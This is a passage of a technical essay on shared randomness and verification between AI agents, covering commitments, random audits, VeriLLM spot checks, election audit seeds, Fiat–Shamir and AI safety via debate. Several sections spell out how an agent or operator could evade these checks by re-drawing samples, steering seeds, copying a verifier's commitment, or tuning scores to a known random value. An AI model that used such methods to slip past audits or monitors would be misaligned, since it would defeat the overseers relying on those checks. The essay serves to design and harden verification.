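Suppose the operator of Alice's agent restores it after a draw to a snapshot taken before that draw. The agent may then generate the same nonce in the next draw. If it does, Carol's agent already knows the nonce from the first opening, so it can find the new bit in at most two guesses and pick the reply that wins. The nonce's min-entropy for Carol's agent is then zero, even though the nonce is 256 bits long and came from a secure generator.

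Answering twice from the same state can even reveal a secret key. In a common identification protocol, the prover has a secret number *x*, and everyone knows *g*ˣ. The prover picks a random *k* and sends *g*ᵏ. The checker replies with a random challenge *e*, and the prover answers with

*s* = *k* + *ex*

The checker can verify this answer without learning *x*, because *k* hides it. But if the checker can reset the prover to the moment before the challenge, it can send a different challenge *e*′ and get *s*′ = *k* + *e*′*x*. Subtracting one answer from the other removes *k*:

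*x* = (*s*′ − *s*)/(*e*′ − *e*)

For example, suppose all values are remainders after division by 11, with *k* = 4 and *x* = 7. The challenges 1 and 3 give the answers 0 and 3. The answers differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so *x* is 3/2, which equals 7 because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves a remainder of 3.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Resettable zero-knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000) studied attackers who can reset a prover as often as they like and make it reuse its random choices. Such attackers could easily break all the zero-knowledge proofs known at the time. Bellare et al. (2001) studied the same threat to identification protocols and also let the attacker use several copies of the prover at once. Anyone who can copy an AI agent is in a similar position.

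In *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) considered the reverse case, in which a dishonest prover resets the checker. If the checker repeats its random choices, the prover can look at the challenge, reset the checker, and prepare an answer. They show how to build zero-knowledge arguments that withstand this attack, provided that collision-resistant hash functions exist. A zero-knowledge argument is a proof that is convincing only if the prover has limited computing power.

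### Fresh randomness and a shared log

The remedy for repeated random numbers is to mix in something that wasn't in the snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek propose hedging, which combines the generator's output with the other inputs to a cryptographic operation, such as the message. If the generator repeats an output but the message is different, the operation still gets a new random value.

Alice's agent can do something similar in a coin flip. Carol's agent sends it a fresh random string before each draw. Alice's agent hashes this string with the draw's name and the output of its own generator, and uses the result for both its bit and its nonce. After a reset, Carol's new string changes both. Carol's agent can't predict them, because the earlier opening revealed only a hash of the generator's output, not the output itself. If Carol's agent deliberately sends an old string, the new draw's name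 still changes the hash. A recent beacon value or a hardware generator could replace Carol's string.

Fresh randomness doesn't stop an operator from running an agent ten times and keeping the best result. If anything, it makes the results more varied. To prevent such reruns, the agents need a record that neither operator can roll back, such as an independent log that accepts only one commitment and one reply for each draw. Carol's agent then posts its bit in the log instead of in a private conversation. Even if Carol's agent forgets everything between conversations, Alice's operator will have only one valid result to show Mary.

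### Tool logs and protected hardware

An independent service that runs the coin tool can sign a record of each request and its result. If the record shows that the tool returned "tails" at 10:02, Dan's agent can't credibly report heads. But the agent may have flipped another coin at 10:01 and hidden the result. To rule this out, the service has to number every flip for a draw and make the whole list available. If the operator runs the tool and holds the signing key, the signature shows only that the operator approved the record.

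A log also doesn't show when the agent chose its rule. Even if the clock in the activities experiment had signed every reading, GPT-5.5 could still have decided afterwards what each reading meant. The rule therefore has to be in the log before the tool call.

Remote attestation lets someone check which program ran on another machine. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner normally can't read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads, then signs the hash together with a fresh string from the checker, using a key certified by the manufacturer. If the hash matches that of a published coin-flipping program, Carol's operator knows that Alice's operator didn't replace or modify the program.

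Attestation doesn't show that the program is free of errors or that its inputs are genuine. Alice's operator can still start the program ten times and forward one result, unless the program keeps count somewhere the operator can't reset. Carol's operator also has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's protection against someone with physical access. Researchers have broken the protection of several such processors.

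### Repeating the computation

Anyone with a copy of the model can also check its output by running it again. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving the provider and the checker the same seed. The method works with samplers that add a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so the checker should get almost the same text.

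Suppose the temperature is 1 and "heads" scores 0.85 higher than "tails", which gives heads a 70% chance. If the seed adds 0.15 to heads and 2 to tails, tails wins by 1. An operator that reports heads has to explain why its computation differed by that much.

Small differences are normal because computers round numbers and may add them in different orders. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of a model on the same input at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs. In their own experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched, and when a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three candidates. A mismatch can also be an honest mistake. A bug in Anthropic's service went unnoticed for weeks while it prevented the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens.

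The checker averages the differences over many tokens and can usually detect a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. But a coin flip may depend on a single token, which Karvonen and colleagues say typically carries too little information to judge reliably. If heads and tails have almost the same total, an operator can report the one it prefers and blame rounding. Changing one token barely affects the average over a long conversation, so the checker should examine the deciding token separately.

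Other checks do not verify how the words were chosen. An activation fingerprint, a compressed record of the network's internal values, can reveal within two tokens that a provider has used a cheaper, less precise version of the model. But the provider could write any text, run the correct model on it, and produce a valid fingerprint.

Zero-knowledge proofs can verify a computation without a second run, but they are slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. That might be acceptable for a one-word coin flip, but a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

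All these checks can succeed even if the operator chose the seed. Even if the model's coin were fair, the operator would need only two attempts on average to find a seed that gives heads. To prevent this, the agents would have to fix the model, prompt and settings first and then take the seed from a later beacon round. But then they no longer need the model, because they can hash the beacon value themselves and get a fair coin without the model's preference for heads.

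## Random audits and spot checks

Suppose Alice's agent has paid 1,000 expense claims, ten of which break the rules, and Carol's agent has time to check 50 of them. If every set of 50 claims is equally likely, the probability that the sample contains at least one bad claim is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *m*)/C(*N*, *m*)

Here *N* is the number of records, *K* is the number of bad ones, *m* is the sample size, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that miss every bad record. For *N* = 1,000, *K* = 10 and *m* = 50, it equals

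950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 0.597

because each of the ten bad claims has to fall among the 950 that nobody checks. The audit therefore catches at least one bad claim about 40% of the time.

A random audit that checks 5% of claims would find at least one bad claim over 99% of the time if 100 were bad, but only 5% of the time if just one was. *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* (Rescorla, 2009) gives the sample sizes needed to find at least one of ten bad units among 1,000. An auditor has to check 148 units for an 80% chance, 258 for 95% and 368 for 99%.

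### What steering costs

If Alice's agent pays claims and knows in advance which 50 Carol's agent will check, it can handle those 50 honestly and cheat on the rest. The audit will then catch no cheating, even if a perfect random generator chose the 50.

Partial knowledge of the seed helps a cheat less. Suppose Carol's agent seeds its generator with the time in whole seconds, and Alice's agent knows only the hour. Alice's agent can list all 3,600 possible samples, count how often each claim appears, and cheat on the ten that appear least. By a rough calculation, this lowers the chance of detection from 40% to about 34%. Rescorla studied a similar weakness in audits where the auditor opens a book of random digits at a random place and reads on. In a table of 200,000 entries, some units come up less often than others, and a cheat with the same book can work out which. Simulated audits that should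 have had an 80% chance of success had only 71.4%. Reaching 80% took 190 checks instead of 148.

Re-drawing does far more damage. If whoever draws the sample wants Alice's agent to pass, they can privately draw five samples and keep the best one. The chance that all five contain a bad claim is 0.403⁵, or about 1%, so they can find a clean sample about 99% of the time. Checking more claims only slows this down. With 258 claims per sample, 14 draws give a better than even chance of a clean one, and 90 draws give a 99% chance. A computer can make 90 draws in well under a second.

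### Records first, then the draw

Four steps, in this order, prevent both kinds of cheating:

1. Alice's agent numbers its records and commits to all of them.
2. The parties get a random value that nobody could have known before, from a beacon round they named in advance or from a joint coin flip.
3. A published rule turns the value into a sample. For example, the rule might hash the value together with 1, then 2, then 3, convert each hash into a record number, and skip repeats until it has 50.
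4. Alice's agent opens those 50 records, and anyone can recompute the sample and check the openings.

Alice's agent learns the sample too late to change its records. Nobody can redraw the sample either, because only one value and one rule determine it. The commitment has to include the numbering of the claims, as *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten) points out for elections. Otherwise, Alice's agent could renumber its claims after the draw and give the bad ones numbers that the rule didn't pick.

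A commitment doesn't show that the list is complete. If Alice's agent leaves out the ten bad claims, no sample can contain them. Carol's agent needs to check the list against a count from another source, such as the bank's total of payments made. It should also treat any record that Alice's agent can't open as bad, since otherwise Alice's agent could claim to have lost the records it wants to hide.

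### Merkle trees

Alice's agent can use a Merkle tree to commit to all 1,000 claims with one short value, then open the claims one at a time. If it hashed all the claims together instead, it would have to reveal all of them to prove the contents of one. Posting 1,000 separate commitments would also work, but it is clumsy.

With four claims, the agent first hashes each one with its number and a nonce, which gives the leaves L₁ to L₄. It then hashes the leaves in pairs and hashes the two results together:

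A = H(L₁, L₂), B = H(L₃, L₄), root = H(A, B)

Alice's agent posts only the root. To open claim 3, it sends the claim, its nonce, L₄ and A. Carol's agent computes L₃ from the claim and nonce, B from L₃ and L₄, and the root from A and B. If the result matches the posted root, the claim is the one Alice's agent committed to. Substituting a different claim would require a hash collision along the path.

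Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 1,024 leaves has ten levels, so a proof for one of 1,000 claims needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. The proofs for all 50 claims come to at most 16,000 bytes.

The nonces matter because every proof reveals hashes of other records. In the example, Carol's agent receives L₄, and without a nonce it could guess a simple claim such as "taxi, $20". The software should also label leaves and inner hashes differently, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as a record.

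### How VeriLLM picks its check positions

*VeriLLM* applies this order to AI computations. Its network divides a language model's layers among many people's machines. For each group of layers, one machine does the computation and several others, the verifiers, repeat it. According to the paper, repeating it takes about 1% of the original computation, because the verifiers already have the finished text and can process all its tokens at once.

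Since most results are correct, a lazy verifier could save even that 1% by always reporting "correct". To prevent this, each verifier posts the Merkle root of the numbers it computed for the last token, before it receives the original machine's numbers. The system then picks random positions, and the numbers each verifier opens there must match the original machine's to within a small rounding tolerance.

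If a share *α* of a verifier's numbers is wrong, the chance that *n* random positions include none of them is at most (1 − *α*)ⁿ. With 5% wrong, checking 135 positions reduces that chance to 0.1%. The verifier's chance of passing is this low only if one mismatch is enough to fail it. The paper states that rule in one place, but its detailed protocol requires only a minimum share of matches. If that minimum were 95%, a verifier with 5% of its numbers wrong would pass nearly half the time.

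The positions come from a hash of all the posted roots, and the last verifier to post can predict and influence them. It already has all the other roots, so it can add a possible root of its own, compute the positions, and try another root if it doesn't like them. The tolerance gives it plenty of roots to try, because changing the last decimal place of one number produces a new root and completely different positions while the number remains acceptable. According to the paper's security analysis, nobody can predict the positions because the hash is available only once every root is posted, but this reasoning doesn't hold for the last verifier.

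How much re-drawing helps depends on how often the cheat would have gone undetected without it. A verifier with half its numbers wrong would need about 2¹³⁵ attempts to pass a check of 135 positions without a mismatch, so re-drawing doesn't help one that computed nothing. It probably wouldn't help one that used a heavily compressed model either, since the numbers from one such model were clearly off at most positions in the paper's test. With 5% wrong, however, about 1,000 attempts are enough, and each takes only a dozen or so hashes. The paper also reports that sampling 0.2% of the numbers instead of 1% raised the rate of missed cheating from below 0.01% to 1.6%. If those misses were due to luck in the draw, a last poster would need about 63 attempts on average at the higher rate.

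The detailed protocol uses a different source of randomness. A coordinator, called the scheduler, feeds the posted roots into a verifiable random function with its own secret key, which stops an ordinary verifier from trying out different roots. A verifier that colludes with the scheduler can still do so, and the paper's threat model includes a dishonest scheduler. The experiments cover compressed models, early stopping, forged outputs and lazy verifiers, with detection rates above 99.8%, but none of the simulated attacks involved re-drawing. Mixing in a beacon value published after the posting deadline would stop both the last verifier to post and the scheduler from re-drawing, but would add a wait of a few seconds.

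The design, as the paper describes it, is also vulnerable to the copying attack on commitments. The leaves contain neither a nonce nor the verifier's name, and all verifiers for a group of layers open the same positions, so a lazy verifier could copy an honest verifier's root and later repeat that verifier's openings.

### Dice in election audits

Several US states publicly draw the samples for election audits. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count, and the rules limit the chance of confirming a wrong result. The sample has to be unpredictable to anyone who might have altered the count, and the losing side has to believe that it was unpredictable.

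WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026 to begin a record 20 audits. Colorado follows a similar procedure, in which the secretary of state picks the contests to audit by the Friday after the election and the draw follows on the 13th day, according to Verified Voting. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) invited the public to attend in Denver or on Zoom, and stated beforehand that the seed would have at least 20 digits, in the order of the rolls. According to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), civil servants then enter the seed into open-source software, which selects the ballots.

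California's rules address re-drawing more directly. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 2 § 20120* requires at least five days' public notice of the meeting where randomly selected members of the public take turns rolling dice to generate the seed. If a two-phase audit needs a second seed, officials must give notice again at least an hour ahead, so they can't secretly re-roll until they like the result. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives a seed, 92657835917072365834, and names the program that turns it into a sample. Observers can use these and the ballot manifest, a list of where the ballots are stored, to reproduce the sample on their own computers.

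Officials could also use dice to pick each record directly, with three ten-sided dice giving a number from 000 to 999. People can follow this without trusting any software, which is why several election researchers recommended it in the 2000s. Cordero, who helped develop the method, recalls that some officials were wary of dice because they feared an association with gambling.

Calandrino and colleagues objected that watching a roll doesn't show that it is fair. A cheat can swap in a loaded die, make one side sticky, or learn to control the throw. If one of the three dice never lands below 5, the officials can never pick a record whose digits are all below 5, so 125 of the 1,000 records are safe to alter. The same die does hardly any harm in a 20-digit seed, because it lowers the seed's min-entropy only from about 66 bits to 65, and Rescorla found that a good generator needs only a modest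 seed to keep a sample unpredictable.

If a 20-digit seed is generated by rolling dice one after another, someone who can force the final roll can influence which sample is drawn. With an accomplice running the software on the first 19 digits, they can choose among ten samples. In an audit with a 95% chance of detecting a problem, at least one of those ten samples will miss the problem about 40% of the time. This would be hard to do in front of cameras, but the last party to reveal in a group draw has the same advantage.

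Calandrino and colleagues propose a procedure for generating a random seed as a group. Each participant takes home five dice, or uses their own, rolls them ten times in private and writes down the 50 digits. They seal the sheet in a signed envelope and put it in a transparent locked box. At the meeting, officials open all the envelopes and a computer combines the digits into a seed. The envelope is a physical commitment, and because it is already in the box, nobody can withhold it after seeing the others. As in other group draws, one honest participant is enough to make the seed random. The procedure takes more organising than 20 public rolls, and observers still need software to check the result.

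### Committing before an agent decides

Drawing the random number only after an agent has committed to its answer can also protect a decision while the agent is making it. Suppose an agent scores two suppliers and a lottery picks between them, with odds proportional to their scores. The first supplier wins if a random number between 0 and 1 is below its share of the total score. If the agent favours the first supplier and knows in advance that the number will be 0.6, it can guarantee that supplier's win by giving it 61% of the total, a share that looks reasonable.

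de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, from the AI lab of the bank Santander, propose fixing the random value before the agent scores anything. Separate code generates the options and commits to the value, the agent gives its scores, and the code then reveals the value and runs the lottery. They tested the whole design on 15 financial tasks with five kinds of attack, switching off one safeguard at a time.

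The tests don't show that hiding the random value helped. The overall attack success rate was 45.3% both with the full design and when the agent could see the value, yet the paper says that exposing it made the system measurably more vulnerable. The attack aimed at the randomness only alternated the scale of the agent's scores from run to run, whereas an agent exploiting a known value would fit its scores to that value. The paper also acknowledges that most combinations had few runs.

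In a follow-up, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, make the decisions in 300 synthetic banking cases per condition. They measured sensitivity to the random seed by combining how often decisions changed with the seed, how often the seed appeared in the answer, and how often the commitment failed its check. The score was 0.070 with the seed hidden and 0.071 with it visible. The similar scores aren't surprising, because the model had no reason to prefer one outcome and so had nothing to gain by cheating. There is better evidence that the order matters in the results from models that read a clock and then decided what its last digit meant.

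*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) uses commitments in model evaluation, where one language model often grades another's answers. The judge posts a hash of its score and a nonce on a blockchain before it can see which model wrote the answer. The judge commits to a score rather than a random value, but the purpose is again to fix a choice before receiving information that could sway it.

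In one pilot, seven judges graded answers to 58 questions, with and without the author's name. Some scores changed noticeably. On political questions, for instance, Llama 3.3 70B gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 1.56 points more when it knew the author. But each broad category had 18 pairs of judge and author, so about one pair per category should pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. One pair passed for factual questions and two for subjective ones. This is weak evidence of bias, though blind grading is sensible anyway.

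The commitment proves only that the score came before the official reveal. The judge's software withholds the author's name, so an operator who controls that software could look at the name first, run the judge until it gives a suitable score, and commit to that one. Pardasani and Singh point out that a judge may also recognise an author by its style. An evaluator could gain more by having the developer commit to the exact model first, then using a beacon to pick the test questions from a large pool.

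### Keeping the sample secret

Calandrino and colleagues prefer a public seed drawn late to a secret one drawn early, because then nobody has to trust the person keeping the secret. This works when the records are already finished. But Carol's agent may want to check next month's claims as they come in, or watch some tasks while Alice's agent runs them. If the list of checks were public, Alice's agent would only need to behave on the listed tasks.

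VeriLLM tries to hide its checks by making them look exactly like customers' requests. Verifiers still seem able to tell the two apart, since a customer's request continues token by token, while a check ends after one pass and asks for a verdict. Hiding the checks may still help if a verifier has to do most of the work before it can tell the difference.

An auditor can keep its sample secret and still let others verify it afterwards. Carol's agent commits to a secret random string before a beacon round. Once the beacon value is published, the agent hashes it together with the string, and the result determines which of next month's claims to check. Carol's agent can't choose the sample, because it committed before the beacon value existed, and Alice's agent can't predict the sample without the string. At the end of the month, Carol's agent reveals the string, and anyone can confirm that it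 checked the right claims.

But Carol's agent, or its operator, can leak the string to Alice's side, and the record would not show it. Two auditors with different operators could each keep a separate string and check 25 claims. If one leaks its string, the other's 25 claims still have about a 22% chance of including at least one of ten bad claims.

### Leaving the selection to ordinary code

None of these procedures needs a language model to choose the sample, and there are good reasons not to use one. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, one model picked requests for audit by their identifiers, while four models almost always followed a random number from ordinary code. If code already supplies the number, it may as well apply the rule too. Anyone can then rerun a few lines of published code and get the same 50 claims, whereas a model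 may answer differently on different hardware. A claim can also contain text meant to sway a model, such as a note that it has already passed review, but this has no effect on code that uses only the claim's number.

de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González offer some support from a related task. Accuracy on their banking cases rose from 42% to 91% when code took over the clear-cut decisions and added other controls. The correct answers, however, came from fixed rules much like the code's own, so some of that gain was built in.

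The best argument for using a model is that it can act on obvious warning signs, which random selection ignores. Carol's agent might notice that one restaurant appears in 40 claims. If each claim it picked had a 10% chance of being bad, 25 picks would catch at least one bad claim about 93% of the time, compared with 22% for 25 random picks. So it makes sense to split the 50 checks, with code drawing 25 at random from the full list and the model choosing the other 25. Even if someone fools the model completely, the audit still has the 22% chance from the random half.

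## Random challenges in debate and interactive proofs

A random audit finds errors in separate records, but some claims, such as the result of one long calculation, can't be split into records. In an interactive proof, a prover with plenty of computing power makes a claim, and a weaker checker tests it with questions the prover couldn't foresee. The method must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can convince the checker of a false claim except with some small probability. Soundness usually depends on the checker's random choices.

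### Checking a product without multiplying

Suppose Alice's agent multiplies two square tables of numbers, the *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*, and claims that the product is *C*. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications, or a billion if *n* is 1,000. Carol's agent can test the claim with Freivalds' check, which is much faster:

1. It picks a vector *r*, a column of *n* random zeros and ones.
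2. It multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result.
3. It multiplies *C* by *r* and accepts the claim if the two final columns are equal.

Each of the three multiplications takes about *n*² steps, so one test takes about 3 million. A correct product always passes.

If *C* is wrong, the difference *D* between the true product and *C* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, in some row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *D* times *r* is *d* × *r*ⱼ + *s*, where *s* depends only on the other entries of *r*. This sum can't be zero both when *r*ⱼ is 0 and when it is 1. These two values are equally likely, so a wrong product passes one test with probability at most 1/2 and *k* independent tests with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty tests accept a wrong product at most about once in a million times and take 60 million steps, still far fewer than a billion. Künnemann's *On Nondeterministic Derandomization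 of Freivalds' Algorithm* describes removing the randomness from this check as an open problem.

The check gives no protection if Alice's agent knows *r* in advance. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). If *r* is (1, 1), the test compares only the row sums, which are 10 and 22. Alice's agent can submit the rows (5, 5) and (10, 12), which have the same sums, and always pass. Against a random *r*, this false product passes only half the time, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both expose it.

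More tests don't help if Alice's agent knows them all. With 20 known vectors and *n* = 1,000, each row of the error has to satisfy only 20 equations in 1,000 unknowns, so there are many wrong products that pass every test.

Biased vectors also make errors easier to miss. If Carol's agent makes up the vectors and sets 85% of their entries to 0, a product with one wrong entry passes each test 85% of the time, so it passes all 20 tests about once in 26 times instead of once in a million.

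### Public and private coins

In a public-coin proof, the checker reveals its random bits as soon as it has drawn them. Freivalds' check works this way, provided Alice's agent has already fixed *C*. Carol's agent doesn't have to keep a secret or even draw the vectors, since a beacon could supply them. A beacon also makes the result convincing to Mary, who otherwise couldn't rule out that the two agents had agreed on the vectors before Alice's agent wrote *C*.

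In a private-coin proof, the checker hides its random bits and sends only questions computed from them. Suppose Alice's agent claims that two networks of points and lines have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Carol's agent picks one network by a secret coin flip, relabels its points at random, and asks Alice's agent which network the result came from. If the structures differ, Alice's agent can always tell, given enough computing power. If they are the same, the relabelled network gives no clue, and Alice's agent has only a 50% chance of answering correctly.

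An agent that can see the coin gets every answer right, whether or not the claim is true. Carol's agent therefore has to hide its coin from Alice's side until the answer arrives, which is difficult if anyone on that side can read its context or its tool's files. Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that two extra rounds are enough to turn any private-coin proof into a public-coin one, at least if the prover has unlimited computing power. A checker that can't keep its coin secret can then still verify the same claims.

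### Replacing the checker with a hash

The Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in the 1980s, removes the need for a live checker in public-coin proofs. The prover hashes the claim and all its messages so far, and uses the output as the challenge. In the matrix example, Alice's agent would hash *A*, *B* and *C*, then stretch the hash into 20 vectors. Anyone can check the proof later by computing the same hash.

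But Alice's agent can now re-draw the vectors. If the first 20 expose its wrong product, it can change the wrong entry from 5 to 7 and get 20 new ones. A live checker would give it only one attempt. With *Q* attempts against *k* tests, its chance of success is at most about *Q* × 2⁻ᵏ, so about a million attempts could be enough to pass 20 tests. With 128 tests, it would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. Those tests take 384 million steps for matrices of this size, which is still fewer than the multiplication takes.

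Extra rounds can greatly reduce the work needed for re-drawing. Suppose a protocol has 20 rounds, and in each one a cheat sends a message and then survives a challenge with probability 1/2. Against a live checker, it survives all 20 about once in a million times. With hashed challenges, it can vary its first message until the first challenge suits it, which takes two attempts on average, and then move on to the second. The whole proof takes about 40 attempts. Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs*, give the general rule that with μ challenges and *Q* hash computations, the method can multiply a cheat's chance of success by about *Q*^μ.

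Many protocols avoid this. A protocol is special-sound if anyone with valid answers to enough different challenges, all from the same point in the proof, can work out the secret the prover claims to know. The identification protocol that leaks its key when someone resets the prover has this property. For such protocols, the loss grows only in proportion to *Q*, however many rounds there are. *The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ_1,…,Γ_μ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (Attema, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to a larger class, in which the rule for "enough" can be more complicated than a number of challenges.

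The hash must also include the claim. If Alice's agent hashed only *A* and *B*, it could compute the vectors first and then choose a wrong product *C* that passes the check. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports a similar mistake in six systems that prove a program ran correctly. The systems did not always hash the public claim before generating the challenges, so an attacker could prove false statements.

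If agents can wait, a simpler option is to post each message in a log that accepts only one version, then take the challenge from a later beacon round. The prover then gets a single attempt at each challenge, but a protocol with 20 challenges needs 20 beacon rounds.

### The attack of 2025

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method usually treat the hash as a random oracle, as the proof for hash commitments does. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with any real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found the same weakness in a class of natural protocols already in use (Fenzi, 2026, *How to prove more false statements*).

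These protocols prove that a computation produced a certain output, and the attack works when a cheating prover can choose the computation. A real hash function is itself a computation, so the prover can include it in the one being proved. The chosen computation can then calculate the challenge in advance and produce a false output that passes verification. Longer challenges don't prevent this, because the attack doesn't depend on drawing a favorable challenge.

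Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the setting "highly contrived" but wrote that the result makes a general security proof for the method impossible. The setting looks somewhat less contrived now that Fenzi has extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. In these attacks, the cheat has to control the code of a program that generates the statement to be proved. Fenzi's remedy is to derive the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. A beacon should stop this kind of attack too, because no program can compute a beacon value that doesn't exist yet.

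### Two provers and a judge

Interactive proofs work for claims with a precise mathematical definition. But whether a contract is fair or a study is flawed depends on human judgement, which theorists model as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult an oracle. Adding a second prover that argues against the first can overcome this limitation.

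Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI models in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models defend opposite answers before a weaker judge, who may be a person, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. They proved that, with perfect play, a fast judge can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi add in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that debate needs equally able debaters, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic.

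### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power. In one, Alice's agent writes out every step of its work, Carol's agent names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Carol's agent can find one wrong step in a million by redoing the work, whereas a judge who checked a single random step would almost never find it. In another version, Alice's agent states where the work stood halfway through, Carol's agent says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left, which takes twenty rounds for a million steps.

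Neither version uses a random value that someone could steer. The judge relies on Carol's agent instead, so the mistake will go uncorrected if that agent has the same blind spot as Alice's or is secretly on Alice's side. A few random checks by the judge would be a weak but independent safeguard.

A third protocol allows for the fact that people disagree. In the paper's example, a debater reviews research on caffeine and learning, and one step asks whether a study has a clear flaw. Each such step works as follows:

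1. Alice's agent states the probability that a person would say yes, for instance 0.75.
2. Each agent asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, they record a yes. For example, 0.6 and 0.9 add up to 1.5, which leaves 0.5, so the answer is yes.
4. Carol's agent can stop the debate if it thinks 0.75 is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people and checks whether the share who say yes is close enough to 0.75.

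If Carol's agent never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final answer. A correct claim then wins at least 60% of the time, and a false one at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority widens the gap. The number of people the judge has to ask doesn't grow with the length of the work, but it is still about 20 million with the constants in the paper's proof, even if the final answer is no more sensitive than a single judgement.

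The draw in step 2 is a coin flip by message that uses separate copies in place of a commitment. The proof needs only one honest agent, whose number must be uniform and independent of everything else in the debate. The proof fails if the other agent can see or guess that number before answering. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, takes the random values from an outside source instead.

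The proof doesn't cover a steered draw, but the rules suggest that an agent controlling the sum could pick the answer at every uncertain step. It could still state honest probabilities throughout, so its opponent would have no reason to stop the debate. If an honest run would end in the wrong answer 30% of the time, a dishonest Alice could get that answer every time. The 40% limit would no longer hold, and repeating the debate would produce the same wrong answer.

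A small bias in the random draws should do limited damage. The paper assumes that changing the probability of every judgement by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K*δ, where *K* is a constant for the task. A bias of δ in each draw should have roughly the same effect. If *K* is 1, the honest side would still win more than half the time with a bias of up to about ten percentage points.

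The judge's choice of people in step 4 is also random. An agent that could influence that choice might find enough people to back a false probability.

### Prover–estimator debate

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake where neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice's agent claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. Both agents know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but Carol's agent can't tell which interval to challenge. If it picks one of ten intervals at random in each of three rounds, it finds the mistake once in a thousand debates, which is too rare to be an efficient training signal.

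In prover–estimator debate, Carol's agent estimates the probability that the main claim is true, rather than having to find the mistake. Alice's agent says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. Carol's agent then gives probabilities for the answers to the subclaims, and Alice's agent picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimates.

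Alice's agent decides which subclaim comes next, so random values affect only the scores. In every round except the last, the protocol uses what the paper calls "trusted randomness" to draw a set of answers from Carol's probabilities, then checks whether these answers would make the main claim true. A similar draw at the start uses Carol's first estimate. Neither debater makes these draws, and the protocol doesn't specify who does.

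Suppose Carol's agent put the main claim at 0.6 and Alice's agent called that too low. Alice's agent gains 0.4 points if the claim comes out true and loses 0.6 if it comes out false, and Carol's agent gets the opposite score. If Carol's probabilities for the subclaims also imply 0.6, the average gain is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

Alice's agent can therefore gain only by finding a real inconsistency. Later rounds count for more, so an honest prover who catches the inconsistency late can make up for earlier losses.

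The guarantee depends on the stability ρ, which measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. With *d* rounds before the last, an honest prover with a stable argument scores at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. A prover that is always wrong scores almost nothing if Carol's agent uses enough computing power. A July 2026 revision corrected the original definition of stability.

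Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't analyse a biased draw, but their scoring rule shows how sensitive the guarantee would be to one. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the honest prover is guaranteed a score of only 1/256. The last round with a draw has a weight of 1/4, so a bias of 1/64 (about 1.6 percentage points) in that draw changes the average score by 1/256. This could cancel an honest prover's advantage or give a dishonest prover the same score as an honest one.

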